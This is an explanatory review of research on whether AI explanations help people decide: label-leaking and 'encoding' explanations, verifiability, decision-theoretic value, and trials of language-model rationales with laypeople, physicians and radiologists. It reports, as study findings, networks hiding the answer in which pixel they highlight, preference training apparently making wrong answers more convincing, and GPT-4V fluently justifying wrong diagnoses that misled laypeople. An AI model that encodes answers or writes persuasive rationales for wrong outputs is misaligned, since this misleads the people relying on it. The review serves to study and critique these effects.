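Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers include extra examples of the model's errors and choose tasks that the observer cannot easily solve from prior knowledge. They also recommend that every such test include a baseline that only leaks the labels. If a real method cannot beat this baseline, a high score is not evidence that the method explains anything. They advise using several observers, favouring more capable ones, and reporting each observer's results separately. They also advise repeating the test often enough to get stable estimates and reporting effect sizes as well as statistical significance.

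The observer models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so they were much weaker than the best models available in 2026. A stronger observer might make better use of explanations, but it would also be better at solving the task itself. People's existing knowledge differs from that of both weaker and stronger models. Few crowd workers could sort leaves by plant family, for example, so it was hard for them to pass the leaf test by Colin and colleagues by solving the task themselves.

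### Explanations that encode the answer

A feature-based explanation can reveal the answer even if the features it highlights are uninformative, because the choice of features can depend on the answer. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, imagine a method for explaining diagnoses of pneumonia or a cold. It highlights the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour otherwise. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but anyone who has learned the pattern can predict the diagnosis from which one is highlighted. Similarly, a method could mark a pixel on one side of the picture for every cat and on the other side for every dog.

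Under their definition, an explanation is *encoding* if knowing which features the method chose to highlight can change the prediction someone would make from those features' values alone. For example, suppose half of all patients have pneumonia. Knowing that a patient is 170 cm tall leaves the chance of pneumonia at 50%, but also knowing that the method chose to highlight height might raise it to 95%.

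An explanation can encode the answer without anyone intending it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined methods that train two networks together, one to select the important features and another to predict the answer from them. With one such method, the second network identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. One pixel reveals very little about a digit, but the first network could recognise the digit and encode it in the position of the pixel it selected. Training rewarded the two networks for correct answers, and this code was an efficient way to produce them.

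An explanation can also encode the answer while highlighting something relevant. Both papers use the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines which scan matters. If troponin is abnormal, the heart scan is informative, and if troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that shows only the relevant scan leaves out the role of the blood test.

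Puli and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this situation, restated here using the same example. Suppose half of the patients have abnormal troponin, and their outcome matches the heart scan 90% of the time. For the other half, the outcome matches the X-ray 90% of the time and is unrelated to the heart scan. Half of the heart scans and half of the X-rays look bad, and the three tests are independent of one another. The chance of a bad outcome after a bad heart scan is then 70%, the average of 90% and 50%. But someone who knows that the explanation shows the heart scan only when troponin is abnormal can infer the troponin result, which the explanation never shows, and raise the estimate to 90%.

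Some automated tests of explanations fail to detect this. Puli and colleagues show that two of them, ROAR and FRESH, give this kind of explanation their best possible score. Both tests check whether the features that remain after removing the highlighted ones can still predict the answer. In this case the remaining features cannot, because troponin is of no use without the scans. The researchers developed an alternative, STRIPE-X, and proved that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. It also detected encoding in a language model's explanations of whether film reviews were positive.

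People would have to see many cases to learn a code based on height and hair colour, or on the position of a pixel, but they can use other codes without learning them. Puli and colleagues describe a review that says the writer's day was terrible but the film was "not great". An explanation method could detect the negative opinion from "not great" but highlight "terrible", because that word suggests a negative review more strongly. A reader who saw only the highlight would correctly predict a negative label, but would probably believe that the writer had called the film terrible.

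### What a good prediction score supports

If people can see the explanation while they predict the AI's answer, a good score shows only that the case and the explanation together are enough to identify that answer. People receiving AI advice can already see the answer, so they don't need to predict it.

A test supports a stronger conclusion if it withholds explanations while people predict, includes many of the AI's errors, and uses a task that people can't easily solve themselves. If people who saw explanations then do better than people who saw the same examples with no explanation or an irrelevant one, the explanations taught them some regularity in the AI's behaviour that carries over to new cases of the same kind. The wolf and husky result comes close to this standard. Participants could recognise the animals, but doing so would not have helped them.

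The pattern people learn may still differ from the AI's rule. Someone might conclude that the classifier labels a picture "wolf" whenever it contains snow, when it actually responds to any large white area. Both rules give the same answers for pictures in which the only white areas are snow, so a prediction test with such pictures can't show which one the classifier uses. A picture of a husky in front of a white wall would show this, and testers can create such cases by deliberately changing the input. People may also predict well without being able to state any rule, as some participants did in the experiment by Baer and colleagues.

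Even an approximate rule for predicting an AI's answers can help people decide when to use it, before it has given any advice. For example, a park ranger who knows that a classifier tends to call any animal on snow a wolf can decide not to use it in winter.

Judging whether a particular answer is correct takes further knowledge. The ranger knows that snow does not make an animal a wolf, and so can dismiss the label "wolf". Someone who has learned that a classifier sorts leaves by their vein patterns may predict its answers very well without knowing whether veins reliably distinguish the two plant families.

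## When an explanation lets a person check the answer

A person deciding on a single case needs to know whether the AI's answer is right. Fok and Weld argue that learning how the AI reached the answer seldom settles this, which would explain why so many explanations fail to improve decisions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To do better than either they or the AI would alone, people have to accept the AI's answer when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.
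2. This requires *verification*, which means establishing whether a particular answer is correct.
3. Most explanations describe how the AI produced its answer. That seldom verifies the answer, because an AI can be wrong for a sensible reason or right for a bad one.
4. Explanations therefore help a person and an AI outperform either alone only to the extent that they make verification easier.

Fok and Weld accept that this may seem self-evident, but they think it needs saying because most research on explanations has aimed instead to show the AI's reasoning accurately.

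### Routes through mazes and highlighted words

Suppose an AI says a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

Highlighted words in a review usually help less. In Fok and Weld's example, a film review opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the text that most influenced that label. The highlights may be accurate, but a reader who looks only at them cannot tell that the label is wrong. To find out, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

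The same style of explanation works better for some factual questions. If a person asks where Albert Einstein was born, an AI might answer "Ulm" and highlight a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Ulm as his birthplace. The person can verify the answer from that sentence alone. Such an explanation therefore helps when the highlighted text settles the question, and two explanations can look alike even when only one of them does this.

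Fok and Weld compare the maze to a group of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One of these is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Every known general method can take exponentially longer as the network grows, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. Computer scientists call such a solution a *certificate*, and the route drawn through the maze plays the same role. The comparison is loose, since a computer can solve an ordinary maze quickly, but people can check a route much more easily than they can find one.

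Checking an AI's answer can save a lot of time. Suppose someone needs five minutes to solve a maze and half a minute to check a route, and the AI's route is valid 80% of the time. If the person checks every route and solves only the mazes where the route fails, each maze takes 1.5 minutes on average (0.5 + 0.2 × 5). Fok and Weld count faster decisions, as well as more accurate ones, as a form of complementary performance.

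Even with a maze, a valid route lets a person verify only that a solution exists. An invalid route doesn't rule out a valid one, so an AI that answers "no route" would need a different explanation, such as an unbroken line of wall separating the entrance from the exit.

An explanation can also make an answer easier to check without fully verifying it. Fok and Weld expect that drawing 90% of the route would still save enough work to be useful. If the question is which of three exits is closest, they expect a single route to help little, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other two. Showing the shortest route to each exit would help more, although the person would have to trust that each was the shortest.

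For some questions, no explanation can let a person verify the answer when the decision is made. Nobody can check today whether a defendant will reoffend next year, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. Checking an answer also requires some knowledge of the subject. Someone who doesn't know that a route can't cross walls cannot check a solution to a maze, and few people could check an AI's reading of a lung scan.

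### The evidence from 29 results

Fok and Weld compared their argument with 29 results from 25 papers. For each result, they recorded whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Person and AI beat both | Ambiguous | Person and AI did not beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
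| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five successes came from mazes, trivia questions, factual questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions where people could interact with the AI. Most of the 21 failures involved feature-based explanations on tasks such as predicting income or reoffending.

Two of the three ambiguous results come from Bansal and colleagues' review and LSAT tasks. The third comes from an image classification study that showed people similar images as explanations. In all three, people who saw the AI's explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence also did better than both, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

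The clean split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results of the studies were known. They also had to answer yes or no, although they describe verifiability as a matter of degree. Another researcher might have put the LSAT result in the "yes" row, since a reader can in principle check an argument about a logic question step by step.

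All five successes also involve puzzles or questions with definite answers, while many of the failures involve predicting uncertain outcomes. In several of the failures, the AI was far more accurate than the people, so they had little chance of improving on it. Either difference could account for much of the pattern even if being able to check the answer didn't matter.

The table omits a study that might count against the theory. Elsewhere in the paper, Fok and Weld cite the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues as a case in which explanations exposed an AI's errors and people working with the AI outperformed either alone. By that description, the explanations helped by revealing the AI's faults, without confirming its answers.

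Two of the five successes are also open to question. In Quizbowl, a trivia game, players see a question word by word and try to answer before it ends. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, recruited enthusiasts and crowd workers to play it with an AI's help. The AI could show its ten best guesses with scores, passages that supported the top guess, and highlights on the important words. Enthusiasts knew enough to overrule the AI when it was wrong. Crowd workers answered more aggressively with its help but were worse at telling useful help from misleading help. A passage that lets an expert verify an answer may therefore not let a novice do so.

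It is unclear whether these players beat the AI. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed this experiment among those in which the AI would have done better alone. They noted that similar systems had beaten top trivia players, but that Feng and Boyd-Graber did not report the AI's exact score on the questions they used.

The Wikipedia result comes from *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), an experiment with 75 crowd workers in each of seven conditions. Each worker saw or heard an AI's answers to 40 questions and accepted or rejected them, gaining 15 cents for each right answer they accepted and losing the same amount for each wrong one. Some workers also received a sentence or paragraph from Wikipedia containing the answer, or a summary written by the researchers. When the AI spoke its answers,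 all these explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones better than its confidence alone did. But they also often misled people into accepting wrong answers.

This is good evidence that a relevant passage can help people judge an answer. It less clearly shows complementary performance, because no group answered the questions without the AI. Participants also could not replace a wrong answer with their own, so they could avoid the AI's wrong answers but never produce more right answers than the AI alone. González and colleagues had also removed questions on which the AI was right but its explanation failed to justify the answer, which made checking answers easier than it would be in ordinary use.

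A stronger test would give people the same task and the same AI answers, and randomly vary whether the explanation lets them check the answer. Radiology would suit this test because a doctor can sometimes look at the part of a scan the AI points to and see whether the finding is there. Researchers would also need to control effort and incentives, which affected how people used explanations in the maze experiments.

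### Measuring verifiability directly

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, avoid judging verifiability after the results are known by measuring it. They ask a rater whether a language model's answer is correct, either with or without the model's rationale. They then sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the rationale. The measure is the average of the four accuracies that raters achieve with the rationale:

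Balanced verifiability = ¼ × (sum of the raters' accuracy in the four groups)

Someone who accepts every answer is always correct in the two groups of right answers and never correct in the two groups of wrong ones, so they score 0.5. They would score 0.5 even if the model were right 90% of the time, although their ordinary accuracy would then be 90%.

Most of the ratings came from three language models, which Zhu and colleagues compared with 19 undergraduates. The students judged whether answers to competition maths problems were correct, and half the answers were wrong. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the rationale. With 152 judgements in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the rationales helped. The students could already work out many of the answers themselves. Language models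 that judged the answers without reasoning first had more room to improve, and rationales raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%.

In the main experiments, which used only language models as raters, more accurate models did not give more verifiable rationales. One model, Tulu 3.1, became much more accurate at school maths during training, but some of its errors became harder to detect. Early in training, raters given a rationale caught 71.7% of the wrong answers they had accepted without one. After developers trained the model further on preferences between answers, that share fell to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. Another possibility is that a more accurate model fails mainly on harder questions, where errors are harder for anyone to spot.

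Rewriting the rationales in a clearer or simpler style did not reliably help, and on school maths it lowered verifiability for all three models tested. Two methods that added information did better. For maths, a model compared the rationale with several other attempts at the same problem and marked where they disagreed, which raised balanced verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked any problems in the text, which raised balanced verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09.

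These gains support the idea that an explanation helps when people can use it to check the answer. But the raters were language models, so people might not benefit equally. With the fact-checking method, a rater who sees a claim marked "incorrect" also has to trust a second AI's opinion, and may be no more able to verify the claim than before.

### Why a perfect reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to give another account of when explanations can help. They describe a decision by its possible actions, the possible states of the world, and a score for each combination of action and state. They consider an ideal reasoner who knows how often each state occurs with each piece of information and always chooses the action with the highest expected score.

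Let *x* be the case, such as a photograph of a bird, and *y* the AI's answer. Many explanations, including the coloured overlays from LIME and SHAP, are computed from these two things, so the explanation *z* is a function of *x* and *y*. In these terms, Guo and colleagues' result about the ideal reasoner is:

Best expected score with *x*, *y* and *z* = best expected score with *x* and *y*

The idea of the proof takes two lines:

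- A reasoner who has *x* and *y* can work out *z*, so being shown *z* cannot raise the best possible score.
- A reasoner who is shown *z* can ignore it, so it cannot lower the best possible score.

The full proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell on when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. The result does not depend on the quality of the explanation, so it applies equally to a faithful overlay, a misleading one and a random choice of highlights.

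Jessica Hullman suggests in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that this may be why some researchers conclude that such explanations can't be useful. But the same reasoning applies to the AI's answer. The AI computes the label from the photograph, so an ideal reasoner who already has the photograph doesn't need the label either. The proposition therefore doesn't justify keeping AI advice while dropping the explanations. Both can be valuable to people, who cannot extract everything a photograph reveals.

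The route through the maze, for example, saves a person most of the work of solving the maze, even though it adds no information that the maze doesn't already contain. A perfect reasoner wouldn't need the route, because it would see at once whether one existed.

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited reasoner who might benefit from an explanation. The first sees the information unclearly, like a doctor who misses a faint shadow on a scan, and an explanation can make the relevant part easier to read. The second understands the probabilities but makes mistakes in deciding what to do, perhaps for lack of time. By comparing the explanation with their own knowledge, this person may be able to estimate how likely the AI is to be right and weight its answer accordingly. Suppose they would price a house at $300,000 and the AI's estimate is $400,000. If they think the AI is 80% likely to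 be right, they might settle on $380,000 (0.2 × 300,000 + 0.8 × 400,000).

Someone who knows nothing about the subject cannot make that comparison. Guo and colleagues conclude that such a person needs an explanation that directly indicates whether the answer is right, such as the probability that the AI is correct. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave measures of uncertainty out of explainable AI, because these measures directly provide the information people need.

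### Three values of an explanation

An experiment may find no benefit from an explanation because the explanation was poor, because people used it badly, or because the task left nothing to gain. Guo and colleagues define three quantities to help distinguish these possibilities:

- The *theoretic value* is how much better an ideal reasoner does with the information in the case than with only general knowledge of how common each outcome is.
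- The *human-complementary value* is how much better an ideal reasoner does with people's own judgements and the information in the case than with people's judgements alone.
- The *behavioural value* is how much better real people do with the explanation than without it, which requires an experiment.

The theoretic and human-complementary values, as defined here, measure how much useful information the case contains, and therefore how much an explanation could help people extract. They do not depend on the explanation's content. The behavioural value can be negative, because an explanation can mislead a real person, though not an ideal reasoner.

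Guo and colleagues illustrate the framework with chest X-rays. A doctor has to decide whether to order a biopsy for a patient who may have a heart problem. They score a biopsy as 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, and they give not ordering one a fixed score in between. If that score is 0.3, an ideal reasoner orders a biopsy whenever the chance of disease is above 30%.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of patients have the disease. An ideal reasoner who cannot see the X-rays should order a biopsy for everyone, which gives an average score of 0.40. Now suppose the X-rays divide patients into two equal groups, with risks of 70% and 10%. The reasoner should order biopsies only for the high-risk group, which raises the average score to 0.50 (the average of 0.7 and 0.3). The theoretic value is the difference, 0.10.

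The doctors' readings of the X-rays already capture some of this information. Suppose their judgements divide the patients into two equal groups, with risks of 60% and 20%. An ideal reasoner who sees only these judgements scores 0.45, and one who also sees the X-rays scores 0.50, so the human-complementary value is 0.05. If an explanation raises the doctors' actual average score from 0.45 to 0.47, its behavioural value is 0.02. That is two-fifths of the possible gain, and a better explanation might help them gain more.

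For their own calculations, Guo and colleagues used hospital records, identifying patients with a heart problem by their blood tests. They trained an AI to predict the problem from the X-rays, and generated overlays and similar cases as explanations. To represent the doctors' decisions, they took existing radiology reports and applied rules based on eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs.

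These reconstructed decisions are a weak substitute for observed ones. A radiologist may have noticed something outside the eight findings, and the calculation would then overstate how much an explanation could add. The doctors also wrote their reports without seeing the AI's explanations, so the records can't show the behavioural value.

In another example, Guo and colleagues estimated house prices from the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material. These facts reduced an ideal reasoner's average percentage error by 24.2 points (95% confidence interval 22.4 to 26.1). They reduced it by only 9 points (8.1 to 9.9) when the reasoner already had people's own price estimates. This means people had already used much of the information, and an explanation that helped them use the rest could reduce the error by at most about 9 points.

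Guo and colleagues also applied the framework to existing data on human decisions, including data from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Adding highlighted reasons to the AI's answer and confidence made no significant difference to accuracy on the beer reviews in that experiment, so the behavioural value of the highlights was not clearly different from zero. A lack of useful information in the reviews is unlikely to explain this result, because a careful reader can usually tell whether a reviewer liked a beer. On a task such as predicting reoffending, even an ideal reasoner might do little better than the participants, so a result near zero would be weaker evidence about the explanation.

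Hullman recommends that researchers calculate the theoretic and human-complementary values before running an experiment, and choose another task if either is small. The calculation is difficult when the cases are images or texts. If every review appears only once in the data, for example, an ideal reasoner with access to the data would know the answer to each. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and require the results to hold on cases they had set aside. The estimates depend on how well the grouping preserves the relevant information.

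### When the person does not see what the AI saw

The proposition assumes that the person has all of the AI's inputs. If the AI used a blood test that the doctor has not seen, an explanation that mentions the result gives the doctor new information and would help even an ideal reasoner. The proposition still holds if the doctor has information that the AI lacks, such as from examining the patient, because a doctor with all of the AI's inputs could in principle work out the explanation unaided.

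Like the AI with the blood test, many language systems have evidence that the person lacks. The system that González and colleagues used searched Wikipedia, while the listener had only the question, so reading out a sentence from an article gave the listener new evidence. The passages in the Quizbowl experiment and the fact checks that Zhu and colleagues added to rationales also gave people new evidence.

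Fok and Weld's successful cases can therefore work in two ways. The route through a maze saves people effort on information they already have, while a Wikipedia passage supplies information they lack. A designer might need to make the evidence easier to check when people already have it, and include it in the explanation when they don't.

Guo and colleagues point out that experimenters can accidentally create a mismatch by showing participants a simplified version of a case while the AI and its explanation use the original. The explanation may then reveal details missing from the simplified version. Participants could even score higher than the supposed maximum for an ideal reasoner, because the researchers calculated that maximum from the simplified version.

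### Whether faithfulness matters

Fok and Weld think that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If an AI guessed that a maze had a solution and another program then drew a valid route, the drawing would be unfaithful to how the AI reached its answer but would still prove the answer right. A complete list of a large model's numerical weights could be perfectly faithful but of no practical use for checking an answer. However, Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do.

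Guo and colleagues also see no guarantee that faithfulness is necessary or sufficient for better decisions. But they disagree with Fok and Weld that an explanation has to allow verification. They think a person can benefit from an explanation that does not directly indicate whether the answer is right, by comparing the AI's use of the evidence with their own knowledge.

The two accounts disagree less than they first appear to. Fok and Weld's leading example of verification is a route through a maze, which adds no information about whether a solution exists. In both accounts, an explanation can help by making existing information easier to use, and the person needs some knowledge of the subject. They differ mainly over how often people gain from comparing an AI's reasons with their own. Guo and colleagues show that people can gain from this in theory, but not that they often do. Fok and Weld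 think the comparison rarely helps enough, because wrong answers often come with credible reasons.

Fok and Weld allow one exception. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt the AI. Unlike someone checking a route through a maze, the doctor is judging the AI's reliability rather than verifying its answer. The answer might still be correct, and the doctor still has to make the diagnosis.

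This use requires faithful explanations. Suppose an AI reads 90% of scans correctly and a doctor reads 70% correctly, and the doctor is equally likely to be right on any scan. On one scan in ten, the AI relies on an irrelevant mark and is right only half the time. If the explanations reveal these cases and the doctor decides them alone, the two together will be right 92% of the time, better than the AI alone, even though the doctor hasn't used the explanations to verify any answers. But if the explanations are unfaithful and highlight irrelevant marks on a random tenth of the scans, the doctor will override mostly correct answers, and their combined accuracy will fall to 88%.

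The AI's real reasons can also matter because they change what a person wants to do. A commenter on Hullman's essay imagined an AI that advises a student not to study physics because it accurately predicts she will probably regret it. If the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. Even though the prediction was correct, they would have learned something relevant to their decision, but only if the explanation was true.

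## What explanations written by language models do to laypeople and doctors

A language model can write a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites a poll by the research organisation KFF in which one in three people used AI chatbots for advice on physical or mental health. Two medical experiments and one on moral judgements have tested how readers respond to language models' explanations.

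### Laypeople judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested AI advice on 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, with the same headline figures.

The laypeople had to decide whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. They first learned a standard checklist for melanoma, which includes asymmetry and an irregular border. Each person then judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of advice:

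- the AI's diagnosis and its confidence
- the same with a heat map of the areas that influenced the diagnosis
- the same with three similar photographs that shared the AI's label
- the same with a rationale written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images

A separate image classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers gave its label to GPT-4V and asked for the reasons, even when the label was wrong. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so it could justify the label but could not report how the classifier had reached it. The researchers told GPT-4V to write short bullet points and include only criteria of which it was certain. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may have made the tone more confident.

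AI advice raised laypeople's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below the AI's own 83.3%. The table shows how much each kind of advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What laypeople saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

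The rationale produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Because there were only two possible answers, these figures also measure agreement with the AI. With a rationale, agreement rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Compared with the bare diagnosis, the rationale raised agreement by 4.8 points when the advice was right and by 6.5 points when it was wrong. It made people more willing to follow the AI, with no sign that they got better at spotting its mistakes.

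Laypeople still did best overall with the rationale because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If they responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the rationale would be worse than the bare diagnosis if the AI's accuracy were below about 58% (where 4.8 × 0.58 ≈ 6.5 × 0.42). With an AI that was right half the time, they would be about four points less accurate with the rationale than on their own.

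The evidence for this pattern is moderate. The four kinds of advice did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, and the extra harm from rationales when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but not by much (p = 0.035). However, the four kinds rank in the same order in every column of the table, and that order fits the earlier finding by Bansal and colleagues that reasons can make people accept advice whether it is right or wrong.

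Accuracy also gives equal weight to missing a melanoma and mistaking a harmless mole for one. Most of the improvement with AI came from laypeople correctly recognising harmless moles, which can spare someone a needless appointment. But missing a melanoma can be fatal, so higher average accuracy does not necessarily make people safer.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how well they could support a diagnosis. Laypeople seemed largely insensitive to these qualities. When the AI was right but its written explanation was poor, the explanation improved their accuracy by 11.7 points more than a heat map did and 9.2 points more than similar photographs did. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The dermatologists agreed with one another only moderately,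 so the distinction between good and poor explanations is imprecise.

Few of the rationales contained a made-up symptom. More often they applied a real criterion to an ambiguous feature. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is on the checklist that participants had just learned, and the mole was somewhat irregular, so a layperson who checked the sentence against the photograph could easily have found support for it.

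When the AI was wrong, laypeople's confidence also predicted their accuracy less well if they had read a rationale than if they had seen another kind of advice.

### Physicians diagnosing skin conditions

The 153 physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses, in order of likelihood, for each of 12 photographs. Most showed one of four diseases, such as Lyme disease, that doctors diagnose less accurately on dark skin. Xu and colleagues chose the photographs so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. In ordinary testing, its average accuracy across the four diseases was about 48%.

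On their own, physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and somewhere in their list in 16.1%. With AI advice, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The diagnosis alone helped most, raising first-choice accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 when the AI also gave a rationale. The estimated effect of adding the rationale, −8.1 points, was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −20.7 to 4.4), so the rationale may have lowered accuracy, made no difference or raised it slightly.

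Physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whichever kind of advice they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department (Columbia DBMI), calls expertise a "firewall".

The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this conclusion, because wrong advice can't lower accuracy much when physicians are right in only about one case in nine. A physician who switches from a wrong diagnosis of eczema to the AI's wrong diagnosis of psoriasis gets the same score. To measure resistance directly, researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

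Physicians also seem to have resisted much of the AI's correct advice. With its help, they put the correct diagnosis first about 33% of the time, although the AI was right about 79% of the time. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in their list about 60% of the time, which suggests that they often added the AI's answer in second or third place. That may be sensible for a doctor who has only a photograph and would normally examine the patient, but by the standard of appropriate reliance, they relied on the AI far too little.

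A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because the students did the same task as the physicians. Students relied on the AI more than physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues also called participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI was correct, and found more of them among the students.

This measure partly reflects skill. Suppose the AI is wrong about two photographs. Someone who ignores it and is right 70% of the time has a 9% chance of getting both wrong and looking deferential. The chance is 25% for someone who is right 50% of the time, and 78% for someone who is right 11.5% of the time, like the average physician. The same problem also affects the study's finding that deferential laypeople had been less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%). People who know less may defer more, but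 the measure would have produced some difference even if they didn't.

Rationales had one apparent benefit for physicians. Physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy when they worked without AI (a correlation of 0.08), but moderately related when they had read a rationale (0.49). Doctors whose confidence tracks their accuracy can use it to decide when to order a test or ask a specialist. However, the reported p-value is what one would expect if the correlation was calculated across about 26 physicians rather than hundreds of separate diagnoses. In that case, the result means that more confident physicians were more accurate, but it doesn't show that each physician knew which of their own diagnoses to doubt.

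Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half of the groups made a diagnosis before seeing it, and the other half saw it immediately and later reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for laypeople or physicians. But among physicians who read rationales, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. With 153 physicians in eight groups, that is a difference of only three or four people. The result is a reason to test the order of advice in a larger study, and to be careful about assuming that doctors' training protects them in every setting.

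### Radiologists reading step-by-step reasoning

The second medical experiment had a more favourable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The cases came from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

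One group worked alone. The other three received advice from GPT-4, which the researchers had asked to diagnose the patient in one of three ways: with no further instruction, by listing and explaining five possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis), or by explaining its diagnosis step by step (a chain of thought).

| Advice | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no help | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
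|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

For the differential diagnosis, the table counts only the first diagnosis on the list. The ranges show how often participants followed GPT-4 when its explanation was correct and when it was incorrect.

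Radiologists who read a chain of thought were 7.2 points more accurate than those who read the standard answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points more accurate than those who read the differential diagnosis. These gains are much larger than the average benefit of about one point in Haag's analysis of earlier explanations. GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists.

The standard answer averaged 63 words and sometimes included brief reasons, while the chain of thought averaged 189 words. The comparison is therefore closer to a short rationale versus a long one than to an explanation versus none.

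### Whether the reasoning helped doctors catch errors

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the differential diagnosis, a list of five options. Radiologists given the list followed its wrong advice in most cases, even though the correct diagnosis was further down the list for three of the seven patients on whom GPT-4's first choice was wrong. The researchers suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop considering other possibilities.

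Reading the longer chain of thought instead of the standard answer did not make radiologists reject wrong advice more often. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30.4% of the time with a chain of thought and 30.6% with the standard answer. When the standard answer gave a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation, they followed it 25.0% of the time.

GPT-4 also gave better advice when it reasoned step by step. It was right about 16 of the 20 patients, compared with 15 for the standard answer. If the two formats were equally correct on the other 19 patients, that one extra correct diagnosis would account for between one and five of the 7.2 points, even if the explanation itself had no effect. For that patient, about 91% of radiologists would follow the correct chain of thought. With the wrong standard answer, about 31% would follow it, and between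 none and 69% would find the right diagnosis themselves.

To remove this advantage, Spitzer and colleagues looked at the patients for whom GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in all three formats. For these patients, the chain of thought had no significant benefit. Radiologists who read it were 94.0% accurate, compared with 95.8% for those who read the differential diagnosis. The researchers object that this analysis leaves out the very cases in which advice made the most difference. The objection is fair, and scores this high also left little room for improvement, so the analysis neither confirms nor refutes the benefit.

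They reply mainly with a statistical model that uses all the cases and adjusts for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. After adjustment, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with a chain of thought as with the standard answer (p = 0.016), and about 2.8 times as high as with the differential diagnosis. This is evidence that better advice was not the only reason for the gain, but it is not conclusive, because the formats were right about different patients, and some patients are easier to diagnose than others.

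Two further adjustments weaken the result. When the researchers adjusted for radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over the standard answer was 7.0 points, but the interval included zero (−0.9 to 14.9). When they adjusted for time spent and text length, the advantage shrank to 2.5 points.

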